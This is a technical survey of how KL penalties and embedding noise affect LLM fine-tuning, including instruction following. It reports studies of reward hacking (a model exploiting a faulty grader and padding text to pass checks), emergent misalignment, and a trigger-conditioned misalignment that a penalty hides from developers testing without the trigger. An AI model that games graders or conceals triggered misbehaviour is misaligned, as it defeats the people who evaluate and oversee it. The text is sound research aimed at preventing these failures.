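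Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models without a KL penalty (β = 0), which shows how much a model can learn when nothing holds it to its starting point. Llama-3.1-8B reached 88.2 on IFEval and Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8, close to the 89.1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after similar training. On the harder IFBench, the base models did better than their instruct counterparts, but the base models were also given a prompt that encouraged them to reason before answering. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't train the base models with a penalty for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this learning a penalty would have prevented.

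In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) varied the KL penalty, starting from models that already followed instructions. They trained Qwen3 models and Tülu 3 with GRPO on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five checkable constraints. A program checked whether responses met the constraints on IFBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request.

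Reinforcement learning with a very light KL penalty (β = 0.001) raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 across five model configurations, but lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. On three broader instruction-following benchmarks, which use a judge to check the content of responses as well as their form, this training improved on the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

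Yoon and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven values of β from 0 to 0.05 and compared these runs with their own method, CALIF, which adds a bonus to the reward. The reference model first writes one response to the request with its constraints and one without them. The program then calculates the per-token likelihood of each response given the request alone. During training, a response that passes at least some checks earns the bonus if its likelihood falls between those two values. A response above the upper value earns no bonus, because very predictable text is often repetitive.

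| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench score | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Checks only, β = 0.001 | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Checks only, β = 0.05 | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.8 | 4.01 |

Raising β protected answer quality, but a β high enough to restore quality fully also removed almost all of the gain on IFBench. The score rose from 22.2 to 23.0, which is about two more of the test's 300 prompts. CALIF kept about a third of the original gain without lowering quality.

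In reinforcement learning, as in supervised fine-tuning, a KL penalty discourages useful and harmful changes alike. With β = 0.001, a response that has become a thousand times more likely than it was under the reference model loses only 0.007 in reward, so the penalty barely discourages the model from writing a few empty words that pass the checks. With β = 0.05, the loss is 0.35, but a good response that satisfies an unusual constraint may need an equally large rise in probability and lose the same amount. CALIF evaluates a response against the request without the constraint, which roughly measures whether the response still answers the question.

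The simple formula predicts far more learning at β = 0.05 than occurred. It multiplies the odds of a fully rewarded response by exp(20), or almost 500 million, so the penalty should hardly have mattered. Part of the discrepancy may come from the gradient, since GRPO usually puts the K3 estimator in the loss. Training also stops long before the optimum, and IFBench uses types of constraint that the model hadn't practised.

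The last of these differences may be important. *Retaining by Doing* trained and tested models on the same kinds of constraint, and there the same weight had little effect on how well Qwen models learned IFEval, although it did matter for the Llama models. A penalty might therefore interfere more with applying a skill to new instructions than with learning the ones in the training set, but the two studies also used different models and training programs. Running the same sweep of β on both IFEval and IFBench would show which difference matters.

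## Does a KL penalty prevent harmful side effects of fine-tuning, and at what cost?

A KL penalty can prevent most of the broad harmful behaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, but it can also stop a model from learning a useful task that conflicts with its earlier behaviour. How much it interferes with learning depends heavily on the penalty's weight and on the prompts used to compute it. The main experiments measured harmful answers, coherence and success at the new task, but none used IFEval or a similar test, so they give little direct evidence about instruction-following.

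### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers, such as suggesting self-harm, to questions unrelated to code. This may happen partly because fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. If so, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the instruct model should help, because the instruct model has had that training.

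Kaczér and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions on other subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

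The researchers also measured how well each model had learned the bad behaviour in its training data, using held-out questions from the same domain. They counted a high score as a success because the bad behaviour stands in for any narrow behaviour a customer might want to teach a model, and a good safeguard shouldn't block all such learning.

A KL penalty at λ = 0.1 reduced misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90% on all four datasets. For models trained on legal advice, for example, the rate fell from 25.29% to 2.21%. The answers also became more coherent. However, the models learned less of the trained behaviour, which fell from 51.60% to 25.69% on code and from 22.73% to 8.73% on legal advice. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

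These figures come from single runs. For legal advice at λ = 0.1, the paper gives 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another, so differences of less than one percentage point mean little. The main effects are much larger.

The table averages the results for five penalty weights over the four datasets.

| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Trained behaviour |
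|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

A very light KL penalty made the models much more coherent without reducing how much they learned. Preventing most of the misalignment required a weight of 0.1, which reduced learning by almost half. At 0.3, the models learned very little.

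Code was an exception. At λ = 0.03, misaligned answers fell from 4.01% to 0.54%, while the trained behaviour stayed at 50.23%. At the same λ, the model trained on medical advice still gave misaligned answers 10.25% of the time. Misalignment from bad medical advice may be harder to prevent because such advice is more similar than insecure code to a harmful answer to an everyday question. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the two were close in meaning.

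Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early, which needs no reference model. In their experiments, misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping before that point eliminated the misalignment and kept 93% of task performance on average. After medical fine-tuning, early stopping could avoid the related problem of broad untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

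Of the things Kaczér and colleagues measured, coherence is the closest to instruction-following. A model that rambles has failed its user, but a coherent answer can still ignore an instruction, such as a word limit.

### Tasks that contradict the reference model

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty interferes with harmless tasks. One of these, OpSwap, is arithmetic in which the symbols have new meanings. For example, if + and × swap meanings, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 is read as (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which equals 8.

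Ordinary SFT scored 30% to 38% on the three versions with changed symbols. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, the model scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. On a version with the usual symbols, the model trained with the penalty scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary SFT.

A more realistic task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.60% after ordinary SFT and 44.55% after SFT with the penalty. Five further runs of ordinary SFT averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the penalty's small advantage is probably real, even though it comes from one run.

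The penalty probably blocked OpSwap for the same reason it interfered with the news questions, which is that the reference model gives the right answer little probability. After "4 + 2 =", it strongly expects 6. In the Faroese task, the answer appears in the passage, so the model can use its existing ability to find and copy the relevant words. The initial score of 0% may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, since only exact matches counted.

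It is still surprising that the model learned nothing on OpSwap at this weight. If the penalty was a forward KL, the mixture formula predicts that a fully trained model would give the new answer a probability of at least 0.91, however unlikely it was under the reference model. Training may have been too short, or the code may have summed the KL term in a way that made the penalty stronger. Scoring by exact match would also hide partial learning. The researchers tried only λ = 0.1 on this task, and a lighter penalty might have allowed some learning.

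In reinforcement learning, accuracy was only slightly lower with a KL penalty of the same nominal weight. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66% without a penalty and to 87.66% with β = 0.1. These are averages over three runs, but the test had only 100 problems and the runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Heavier penalties clearly lowered accuracy, to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1.

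More than half of the maximum reward in this experiment was for following a required output format. This format was one fixed instruction, and the paper doesn't report how often the model followed it.

### Mixing in safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues prefer to leave the loss alone and add safe examples to the training data. These are harmless requests with helpful responses, and the researchers added 5% as many as there were harmful examples. Their best method, Interleaving++, selects examples that a misaligned model finds much harder to predict than an aligned model does. For each response, it calculates

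score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where each L is the average loss per token and ε is a small number that keeps the score from becoming extreme when the aligned model's loss is very low. To get L_misaligned, the researchers averaged the losses of several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. They kept the examples with the highest scores but removed refusals, which tended to make the trained model's answers to general questions less coherent.

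The table compares these methods on the 7B model, again averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Same kind of requests, the model's own responses | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

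Interleaving++ prevented slightly more misalignment than the KL penalty and didn't reduce learning, but models trained with it gave incoherent answers far more often. A developer who cares most about learning the new task would choose Interleaving++, while one who wants reliable answers outside that task might prefer the penalty.

The comparison also depends on model size. On the 32B model, adding selected examples at 5% left more misalignment than the KL penalty did on three of the four datasets. Adding the model's own responses at 20% reduced misaligned answers to 0% after training on code, 0.18% after training on legal advice and 2.25% after training on medical advice. Fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent, and the model kept at least 80% of the trained behaviour. This fits the earlier evidence that on-policy data causes less forgetting.

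Safe examples might also preserve instruction-following, because they give the model practice at carrying out ordinary requests. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this.

### Penalizing changes on separate prompts

A KL penalty computed on separate text, as in the unlearning example, does not directly oppose what the harmful data teaches. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this approach by training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and applying the penalty to about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.

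The researchers compared methods by plotting the share of misaligned answers to medical questions, which training was meant to raise, against the share of aligned answers to general questions. Varying a method's strength traces a curve, and a better method's curve lies closer to the corner where both shares are high. Every method involved a trade-off between the two. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best curves, and longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further.

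Mixing the same 300 or so examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight increased alignment but made the model worse at the medical task. This seems to conflict with the good results Kaczér and colleagues got from a similar number of random safe examples, about 270. The examples themselves may explain the difference. Azarbal and colleagues got better results from mixing in a more diverse safety dataset, and they acknowledge that some responses in the original set weren't very aligned.

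They think the penalty beat mixing because the example responses came from other sources. Training on those responses teaches the model their particular wording, while the penalty only preserves the model's own predictions. In the comments on the article, a reader suggested that the two methods should be much the same if the model wrote the responses itself.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for that suggestion in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when its system prompt, the standing instruction before a user's message, was "You are a helpful assistant." After ordinary SFT, the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. Adding a forward KL penalty computed without a system prompt changed these figures to 61.0% and 4.5%. Replacing the penalty with training on the starting model's own responses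 gave almost the same result, 62.7% and 4.0%.

Here the penalty confined a behaviour to its training context without weakening it there, which Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on the task data couldn't do. But this kind of penalty can also hide harmful behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a random code in the system prompt. Without a penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.7% of the time when the code was present and 49.3% when it was absent. With the penalty, the figures were 61.3% and 4.6%, so a developer who tested the model without the code would see few misaligned answers.

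Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment shows that the separate prompts may have to closely match the behaviour at risk. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer, and the model learned to agree with incorrect answers too. They tried to prevent this with alignment data in which an assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on this data was promising, but another method, which removes the part of each update that would affect the model's behaviour on the data, did better. The results varied a lot between runs. In this setting, only examples about greatest common divisors reduced false agreement on questions about them.

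Azarbal and colleagues measured medical answers and general alignment in the first experiment, and maths ability and false agreement in the second. They didn't measure instruction-following in either.

### When the new behaviour should spread

These tests may make a KL penalty look better than it is. Riché, Tan and colleagues point out in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that if the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted behaviour is broad, any method that limits generalization will score well. In practice, developers often want a model to generalize widely from its training.

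They therefore used training data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, both of which could generalize. In one case, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French, wanting the model to answer in French on any subject without becoming broadly misaligned. They computed the KL penalty on a neutral set of instructions. For each of nine such tests, they chose the best of three penalty weights.

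The penalty still had the worst overall results of the four existing methods compared, although the margins of error were wide. In the French example, this is because a penalty that keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions the same discourages harmful answers, but also discourages answers in French.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tested SFT with a range of KL weights on two families of models. Heavier penalties generally reduced changes in alignment, including improvements.

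### How long the penalty has to last

A model that avoids misalignment during fine-tuning may still develop it later. Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but Kaczér and colleagues report that it returned after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful in one area only, and is a more stable solution. If they are right, a provider would have to keep the penalty in place through every later round of training on the harmful data, because the model would quickly become misaligned without it.

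For other traits, a temporary penalty seems to be enough. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write number sequences or solutions to maths problems. After removing any that mentioned the animal, they trained another copy of the model on the rest. The copy sometimes became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

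Their remedy, liminal training, uses a forward KL penalty that fades during training. If t is the fraction of training completed, the weight over three epochs is

λ(t) = 1 for t ≤ 1/3, and 1.5 · (1 − t) afterwards

The penalty therefore stays at full strength for the first epoch and then falls steadily to zero.

Across five models trained on the maths data, ordinary SFT raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.32 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose by 23.0 points with ordinary SFT and 22.2 with liminal training. Most of the animal effect came from one Gemma model, and one Llama model gained 7.3 points less in maths with liminal training than with ordinary SFT.

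Yanagisawa and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths solutions written in French, then asked it questions in English. The unwanted trait here was answering in French.

| Penalty | Answers in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
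| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Applying the penalty only in the first epoch may be the best compromise. It kept most of the gain in maths and almost entirely prevented answers in French. The French figures are averages over the course of training, which makes the last-epoch penalty look worse because the model had already trained for two epochs without one. Answers in French must have stayed rare in the two epochs after the early penalty ended, because otherwise the average for that run would have been much higher than 7.3%.

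The timing of the penalty mattered more for learning maths than for avoiding French. A penalty that increased from zero prevented answers in French just as well as a constant one, but both removed most of the gain in accuracy.

It's unclear whether a fading penalty would also work against emergent misalignment. Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably pass on misalignment through unrelated data, so they couldn't test the penalty against it. Early stopping didn't prevent the animal preferences in their experiments, though it worked for Schreiber and Goldstein. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured task learning with GSM8K and say they didn't comprehensively test some side effects, including those on instruction-following.

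### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can have a harmful side effect called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Zhao and colleagues studied this by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that had a faulty grader. The model could earn full marks by writing its own test function that ran without an error. After ordinary training, it used this exploit in 42% to 55% of its responses to new problems, depending on the system prompt.

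The researchers trained the model with a system prompt that described it as an expert programmer. They then had it write responses without a system prompt and computed a reverse KL penalty on those, with a weight of 0.05. For comparison, they tried an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight on the responses used for training.

Both penalties nearly eliminated the exploit. Averaged over four system prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% with no penalty, 40.3% with the ordinary penalty and 44.2% with the new penalty, which is computed without a system prompt. The test had only 150 problems, so the difference between the two penalties is about six problems, and results varied by several percentage points between runs. The evidence that the new penalty preserves accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it prevents the exploit.

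Even with the training prompt, the new penalty prevented the exploit, whereas the goblin habit had persisted. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because SFT trains the model directly on examples of the behaviour, while in reinforcement learning the model has to find an exploit by chance before training can reward it. A penalty that makes the exploit rarer gives training fewer chances to reinforce it.

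A KL penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to keep the exploit to at most 0.7% of responses to prompts that didn't ask for it. Higher weights, up to 1, mainly reduced accuracy.

One of the four system prompts told the model not to reward hack, which makes it a narrow test of instruction-following. The model trained without a penalty disobeyed in 53.6% of its responses, and the model trained with the new penalty never did. But when another prompt explained the exploit and told the model to use it, the model trained with a penalty weight of 0.01 did so in only 7.6% of its responses. The penalty seems to have made the exploit rare whatever the instructions were, so perfect compliance with the first prompt doesn't show that the model had become better at following instructions.

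## How does noise added during training work, and does it keep a model near its base?

Noise added during training makes a model depend less on the exact values of its inputs, which reduces overfitting. It doesn't hold the model near its base the way a KL penalty can, because the calculation doesn't refer to the base model. Noise could still reduce drift as a side effect, but the main experiments measure overfitting or the usefulness of a model's internal features, not its distance from the base.

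### The steps of NEFTune

A language model first converts each token it reads into an embedding, a list of d numbers, so an example of L tokens becomes Ld numbers. For each of these numbers, NEFTune draws a random value uniformly between −1 and 1, multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where α sets the strength of the noise, and adds the result to the number.

The rest of the step is ordinary SFT, with the usual loss computed from the noisy embeddings. NEFTune draws new noise each time it uses an example. After training, the model runs without noise. NEFTune needs no reference model or extra forward pass.

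With L = 512 tokens, d = 4,096 and α = 5, the scale is 5/√2,097,152, so the noise changes each number by at most about 0.0035. The square of a random value between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so the full noise vector has length α/√3, or about 2.9. This total is the same for every example, so shorter examples get more noise per token. With 50 tokens, each number can change by up to 0.011.

Jain and colleagues checked whether noise this strong turns one token into another. They added it to 5,200 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model, and found the real embedding nearest to each noisy one. No token changed at strengths up to 15, the highest they used in training, though some did at 25. NEFTune therefore shifts each token's embedding slightly without turning it into a different token.

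NEFTune's benefit also doesn't depend much on training the embedding table. When Jain and colleagues froze the table and trained the other layers, NEFTune kept about nine-tenths of its gain on AlpacaEval.

### Why noise has a smoothing effect

Let x stand for all Ld input numbers, ε for the noise and ℓ(x) for the loss on one example. If the noise is small,

ℓ(x + ε) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to each input number and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe curvature. The noise is positive as often as negative, so the term with g averages to zero. The random values are independent of each other, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the average of the last term. Each noise value has a mean square of α²/(3Ld), which gives

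average of ℓ(x + ε) ≈ ℓ(x) + [α² / (6Ld)] · tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of H's Ld diagonal entries, so the extra loss equals α²/6 times the average curvature per input number. The multiplier α²/6 is about 4.2 at α = 5 and 37.5 at α = 15.

Suppose two models both have a loss of 1.00 on an example. Shifting the embeddings slightly one way and then the opposite way gives the first model losses of 0.99 and 1.03, and the second 0.90 and 1.50. Ordinary SFT scores the two models equally. With noise, their average losses are 1.01 and 1.20, so training favours the first.

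The formula has a gap, because curvature can be negative, in which case noise would lower the loss. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, dealt with this problem for neural networks in general. He assumed small noise, plenty of data, and a network flexible enough to match the average target for each input. Near that optimum, the terms that could be negative cancel out. For a network trained with cross-entropy whose output y is a probability, the remaining penalty is

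½ η² · Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² / [y(1 − y)]

where η² is the mean square of the noise on each input, or α²/(3Ld) in NEFTune. This penalty is never negative, and it grows with how quickly the output changes as the inputs change. A language model partway through fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't meet Bishop's conditions, so the curvature terms may still matter there.

To the same order of approximation, Bishop's penalty is also the average KL divergence between the network's output on the clean input and its output on the noisy one. Training with noise therefore resembles training with a KL penalty that uses the model itself as the reference instead of its base.

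The noise penalty therefore differs from the constraints in the earlier sections. Unlike a KL penalty toward the starting model, it isn't zero at the starting point, so it can change the first training step. A model that had forgotten everything and gave the same response to every prompt would incur no noise penalty, since its output wouldn't depend on the input.

### Penalties on the difference that noise makes

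Some methods compute this self-comparison explicitly and add it to the loss. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, look for the small change to the embeddings that alters the model's output most, and penalize the resulting difference:

λ · max KLₛ(f(x′), f(x)), over all x′ within a small distance of x

Here f gives the model's output probabilities, and KLₛ is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. To find x′, the program starts with a tiny random change and adjusts it to increase the divergence, which takes at least one extra forward and backward pass.

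Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, dropped the search. Their method, R3F, uses random noise z and penalizes

λ · KLₛ(f(x), f(x + z))

The R3F paper counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, an ordinary training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, an R3F step as much as four, and a SMART step as much as at least six. The paper tests R3F mainly on text classification and summarization, where R3F did as well as SMART or better.

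Aghajanyan and colleagues present R3F as a way to limit how far a model's internal representations move during fine-tuning. They start from a constraint on the KL divergence between the model before and after each update, which would limit that movement directly. Their final penalty instead compares the current model's outputs on two versions of the input, so experiments are needed to show whether it limits movement in practice.

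R3F's noise was also extremely small, with a scale of 0.00001, compared with up to 0.0035 per number in the NEFTune example. The second-order penalty grows with the square of the noise, so at λ = 1 R3F's penalty would be tens of thousands of times weaker. The comparison is rough because the models and their embeddings differ, but it's hard to see how such a weak penalty could keep a model near its base.

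SMART has a second component that does tie the model to its pre-trained version. It penalizes divergence between the current model's outputs and those of a running average of its earlier versions, which begins as the pre-trained model. With the paper's settings, the pre-trained weights would make up about 15% of that average after 1,000 updates and almost none of it after 10,000. Because the average changes as the model trains, the penalty slows drift but doesn't set a fixed limit on it. A test of SMART as a whole can't show that the noise component keeps a model near its base, since this second component could be responsible.

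### Other kinds of noise

In *SymNoise* (2023), Yadav and Singh replace NEFTune's random values with a choice between −1 and 1, each with probability ½. They add the noise to one copy of the example, subtract the same noise from another, and train on both. Averaging the two losses gives

½ [ℓ(x + ε) + ℓ(x − ε)] ≈ ℓ(x) + ½ εᵀHε

The slope term cancels within each step instead of only on average, so the training signal is less erratic. The penalty is also three times as large at the same α, because the square of each random value is now always 1 instead of averaging 1/3. SymNoise and NEFTune at equal α therefore differ in the amount of noise as well as its symmetry. Processing two copies of each example also roughly doubles the compute per step.

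Yadav and Singh's training procedure discourages curvature through the average loss, as NEFTune does. They say that the aim is to control curvature by making the model respond identically to x + ε and x − ε, but that condition restricts the slope instead, because a function that curves sharply and symmetrically around x also satisfies it.

Noise can go into the network's inner layers instead. In NoiseFiT, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) compare each layer's activations with and without noise and compute a signal-to-noise ratio, the average size of the activations divided by the average change. They then add noise to a fixed number of layers, usually three, with either the highest or the lowest ratios. They scale it to the spread of the activations and to the model's uncertainty about the next token. The loss is

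0.5 · cross-entropy + 0.5 · KL(clean ‖ noisy) + 0.1 · KL(noisy₁ ‖ noisy₂)

Both KL terms compare passes through the model being trained, as in R3F. The best layers for adding noise varied. In Mistral-7B, adding noise to the three layers with the lowest ratios raised the BIG-Bench Hard score from 44.34 to 45.84, while a small Llama model did best on maths with noise in the layers with the highest ratios. Khadangi and colleagues tried several noise strengths and sets of layers, so the best results are partly due to picking the settings that scored highest.

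NoisyTune adds noise to the model's weights instead of its input, so the model differs from its base even before it has learned anything from the new data.

### What the overfitting experiments show

Jain and colleagues suggest that NEFTune lets a model make more use of the base model's knowledge and behaviour by reducing overfitting. They also say they do not conclusively understand why the method works.

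Their evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca with and without noise. When they measured loss with the noise turned off, the NEFTune model had a significantly higher loss than the model trained without noise on the Alpaca training examples, and a slightly lower loss on examples from Evol-Instruct. In the copying test described earlier, its answers also overlapped less with the training responses, as measured by ROUGE-L and BLEU.

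The loss results are good evidence of reduced overfitting, although Evol-Instruct isn't a fully independent test because its instructions are ChatGPT rewrites of Alpaca's. Its responses are also about five times as long as Alpaca's, so a model that had learned to stop early would do badly on them. NEFTune may have lowered the loss partly by weakening this one habit.

The overlap results are harder to interpret because the NEFTune model writes much longer answers. On AlpacaEval, its answers averaged about 170 words, compared with 60 for the model trained without noise. If a model copied a 45-word training response exactly and then continued to 170 words, its ROUGE-L score, in the usual balanced form, would fall from 1 to about 0.42. Some of the measured reduction in copying may therefore come from extra text after a copied beginning.

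Nam, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, provide a different kind of evidence that noise makes learning less superficial. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmful answers for five steps. On one set of harmful requests, the model then complied 34.8% of the time if the refusal training had used ordinary SFT and 29.1% if it had used NEFTune. On another set, the figures were 55% and 37%. Noise seems to have made the refusals somewhat harder to undo, but this experiment tests whether a model keeps what fine-tuning taught it, not whether it keeps the base model's abilities.

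### Why less overfitting needn't mean less drift

A model can move away from its training data without moving towards its base. The base model in the earlier example answers a question 10% of the time and continues the text the other 90%. If all the training examples are short answers, a model trained with ordinary SFT could give a short answer with probability 0.95, give a long answer with probability 0.04, and continue the text with probability 0.01. After training with noise, those probabilities could be 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01.

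The noisy model copies the training data less, but whether it is closer to the base depends on how the base model divided its answers between short and long. The table gives the reverse KL from the base in two cases, using probabilities invented for illustration.

| Base model: short answer | Base model: long answer | KL after ordinary SFT | KL after SFT with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.58 | 2.24 |
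| 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.72 |

In the first case noise reduces drift, and in the second it increases it, although the fall in copying is identical.

Jain and colleagues' hypothesis could still be right in a weaker sense. After training on Alpaca, the NEFTune model's answers were several times longer than the training responses without being more repetitive, so the extra content must come largely from what the model learned in pre-training. But a model can use this knowledge in answers its base would almost never have written.

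They compared the embedding tables of several models by measuring how similar the embeddings in each table were to one another. The overall pattern was the same for models fine-tuned with and without noise. This is weak evidence about drift, because ordinary SFT also left the pattern unchanged, and most of what fine-tuning changes is in other layers.

A direct test would run the base model and both fine-tuned models on the same text and compute the KL divergence from the base at each token. The study of in-context learning described earlier made this measurement for Mistral-7B after ordinary fine-tuning, so the measurement is straightforward. The fine-tuned models would need to follow instructions equally well, because a model that had learned less would also be closer to its base.

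### Does noise preserve what the model had?

The nearest available evidence comes from probing, in which researchers fine-tune a model on one task, freeze it, and train a single new output layer for a second task. If the new layer does well, the frozen model's representations still hold information useful for the second task.

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model for understanding text, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then probed it on six other tasks. On each task, either R3F or a stricter version of it did better than both ordinary fine-tuning and SMART.

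A later comparison didn't reproduce this advantage for R3F. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, fine-tuned BERT-large, a similar model, on each of eight tasks and probed it on twelve others. Their own method penalizes changes from the pre-trained model's representations. One version penalizes any change, while another allows changes that a small network can reverse.

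| Fine-tuning method | Average probing score |
|---|---|
| R3F | 38.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4 |
| Random noise on embeddings | 41.7 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights | 43.2 |
| Resetting the top layers before fine-tuning | 44.0 |
| Penalty on irreversible changes in representations | 47.1 |
| Penalty on any change in representations | 48.1 |

Embedding noise helped a little, but more than half of its average gain came from one of the eight starting tasks. The three penalties that use the pre-trained model as a reference all did better. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which may have suited some better than others and could partly explain R3F's poor result.

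Probing scores measure how much useful information survives, and they don't measure distance from the base either. Resetting the top layers replaces pre-trained weights with random ones, which takes the model further from where it started, yet this scored higher than the penalty on changes in the weights. Judged by these scores, noise was a weak substitute for a reference model.

Newer language models show even less effect. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned three base models and one instruct model on school maths problems and, separately, on 3,000 general instructions. Across all eight runs, average scores for knowledge and for reasoning differed by less than one point between NEFTune and ordinary SFT. In most runs, there was little forgetting to prevent. The clearest exception was Llama-2-7B trained on general instructions, whose reasoning score fell from 60.4 to 57.3 with ordinary SFT and to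 56.6 with NEFTune. Including the instructions in the loss, the remedy Shi and colleagues proposed, gave 62.0 in the same comparison.

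## Does training noise improve or damage instruction-following?

Adding noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning often makes a judge model prefer the fine-tuned model's answers, partly because those answers are longer. Light noise rarely does much damage in the available tests. The evidence is much less clear on whether noise helps a model follow precise instructions, such as a word limit. The one set of IFEval results discussed here is mixed, and it comes from a method that combines noise with other training changes.

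### The 2023 results

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four datasets, with and without NEFTune. Besides Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, they used ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenPlatypus, which mostly contains science and logic questions. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 1.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the average answer length in characters.

| Training data | Win rate, ordinary SFT | Win rate, NEFTune | Length, ordinary SFT | Length, NEFTune |
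|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The method became well known for its 35-point gain on Alpaca, but the gains on the other datasets were only 8 to 9 points.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate on Alpaca rose from 48.26% to 62.55%, less than half the gain measured with GPT-4. On ShareGPT, it rose only from 63.48% to 64.22%. ChatGPT seems to be the less discriminating judge. It gave Llama-2-7B a win rate of 22.17% before any fine-tuning, while Shi and colleagues measured 0.01% with GPT-4.

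NEFTune also raised the win rates of larger models. With Evol-Instruct as the training data, Llama-2-13B went from 72.61% to 82.04% and Llama-2-70B from 75.03% to 88.81%.

The gains were smaller with QLoRA, which stores the original weights at low precision and trains only a low-rank adapter. With α = 5 and ChatGPT as the judge, the 7B and 13B models gained 4 to 6 points. A first-generation 30B Llama model rose only from 41.06% to 41.12%, although it reached 43.11% with α = 10.

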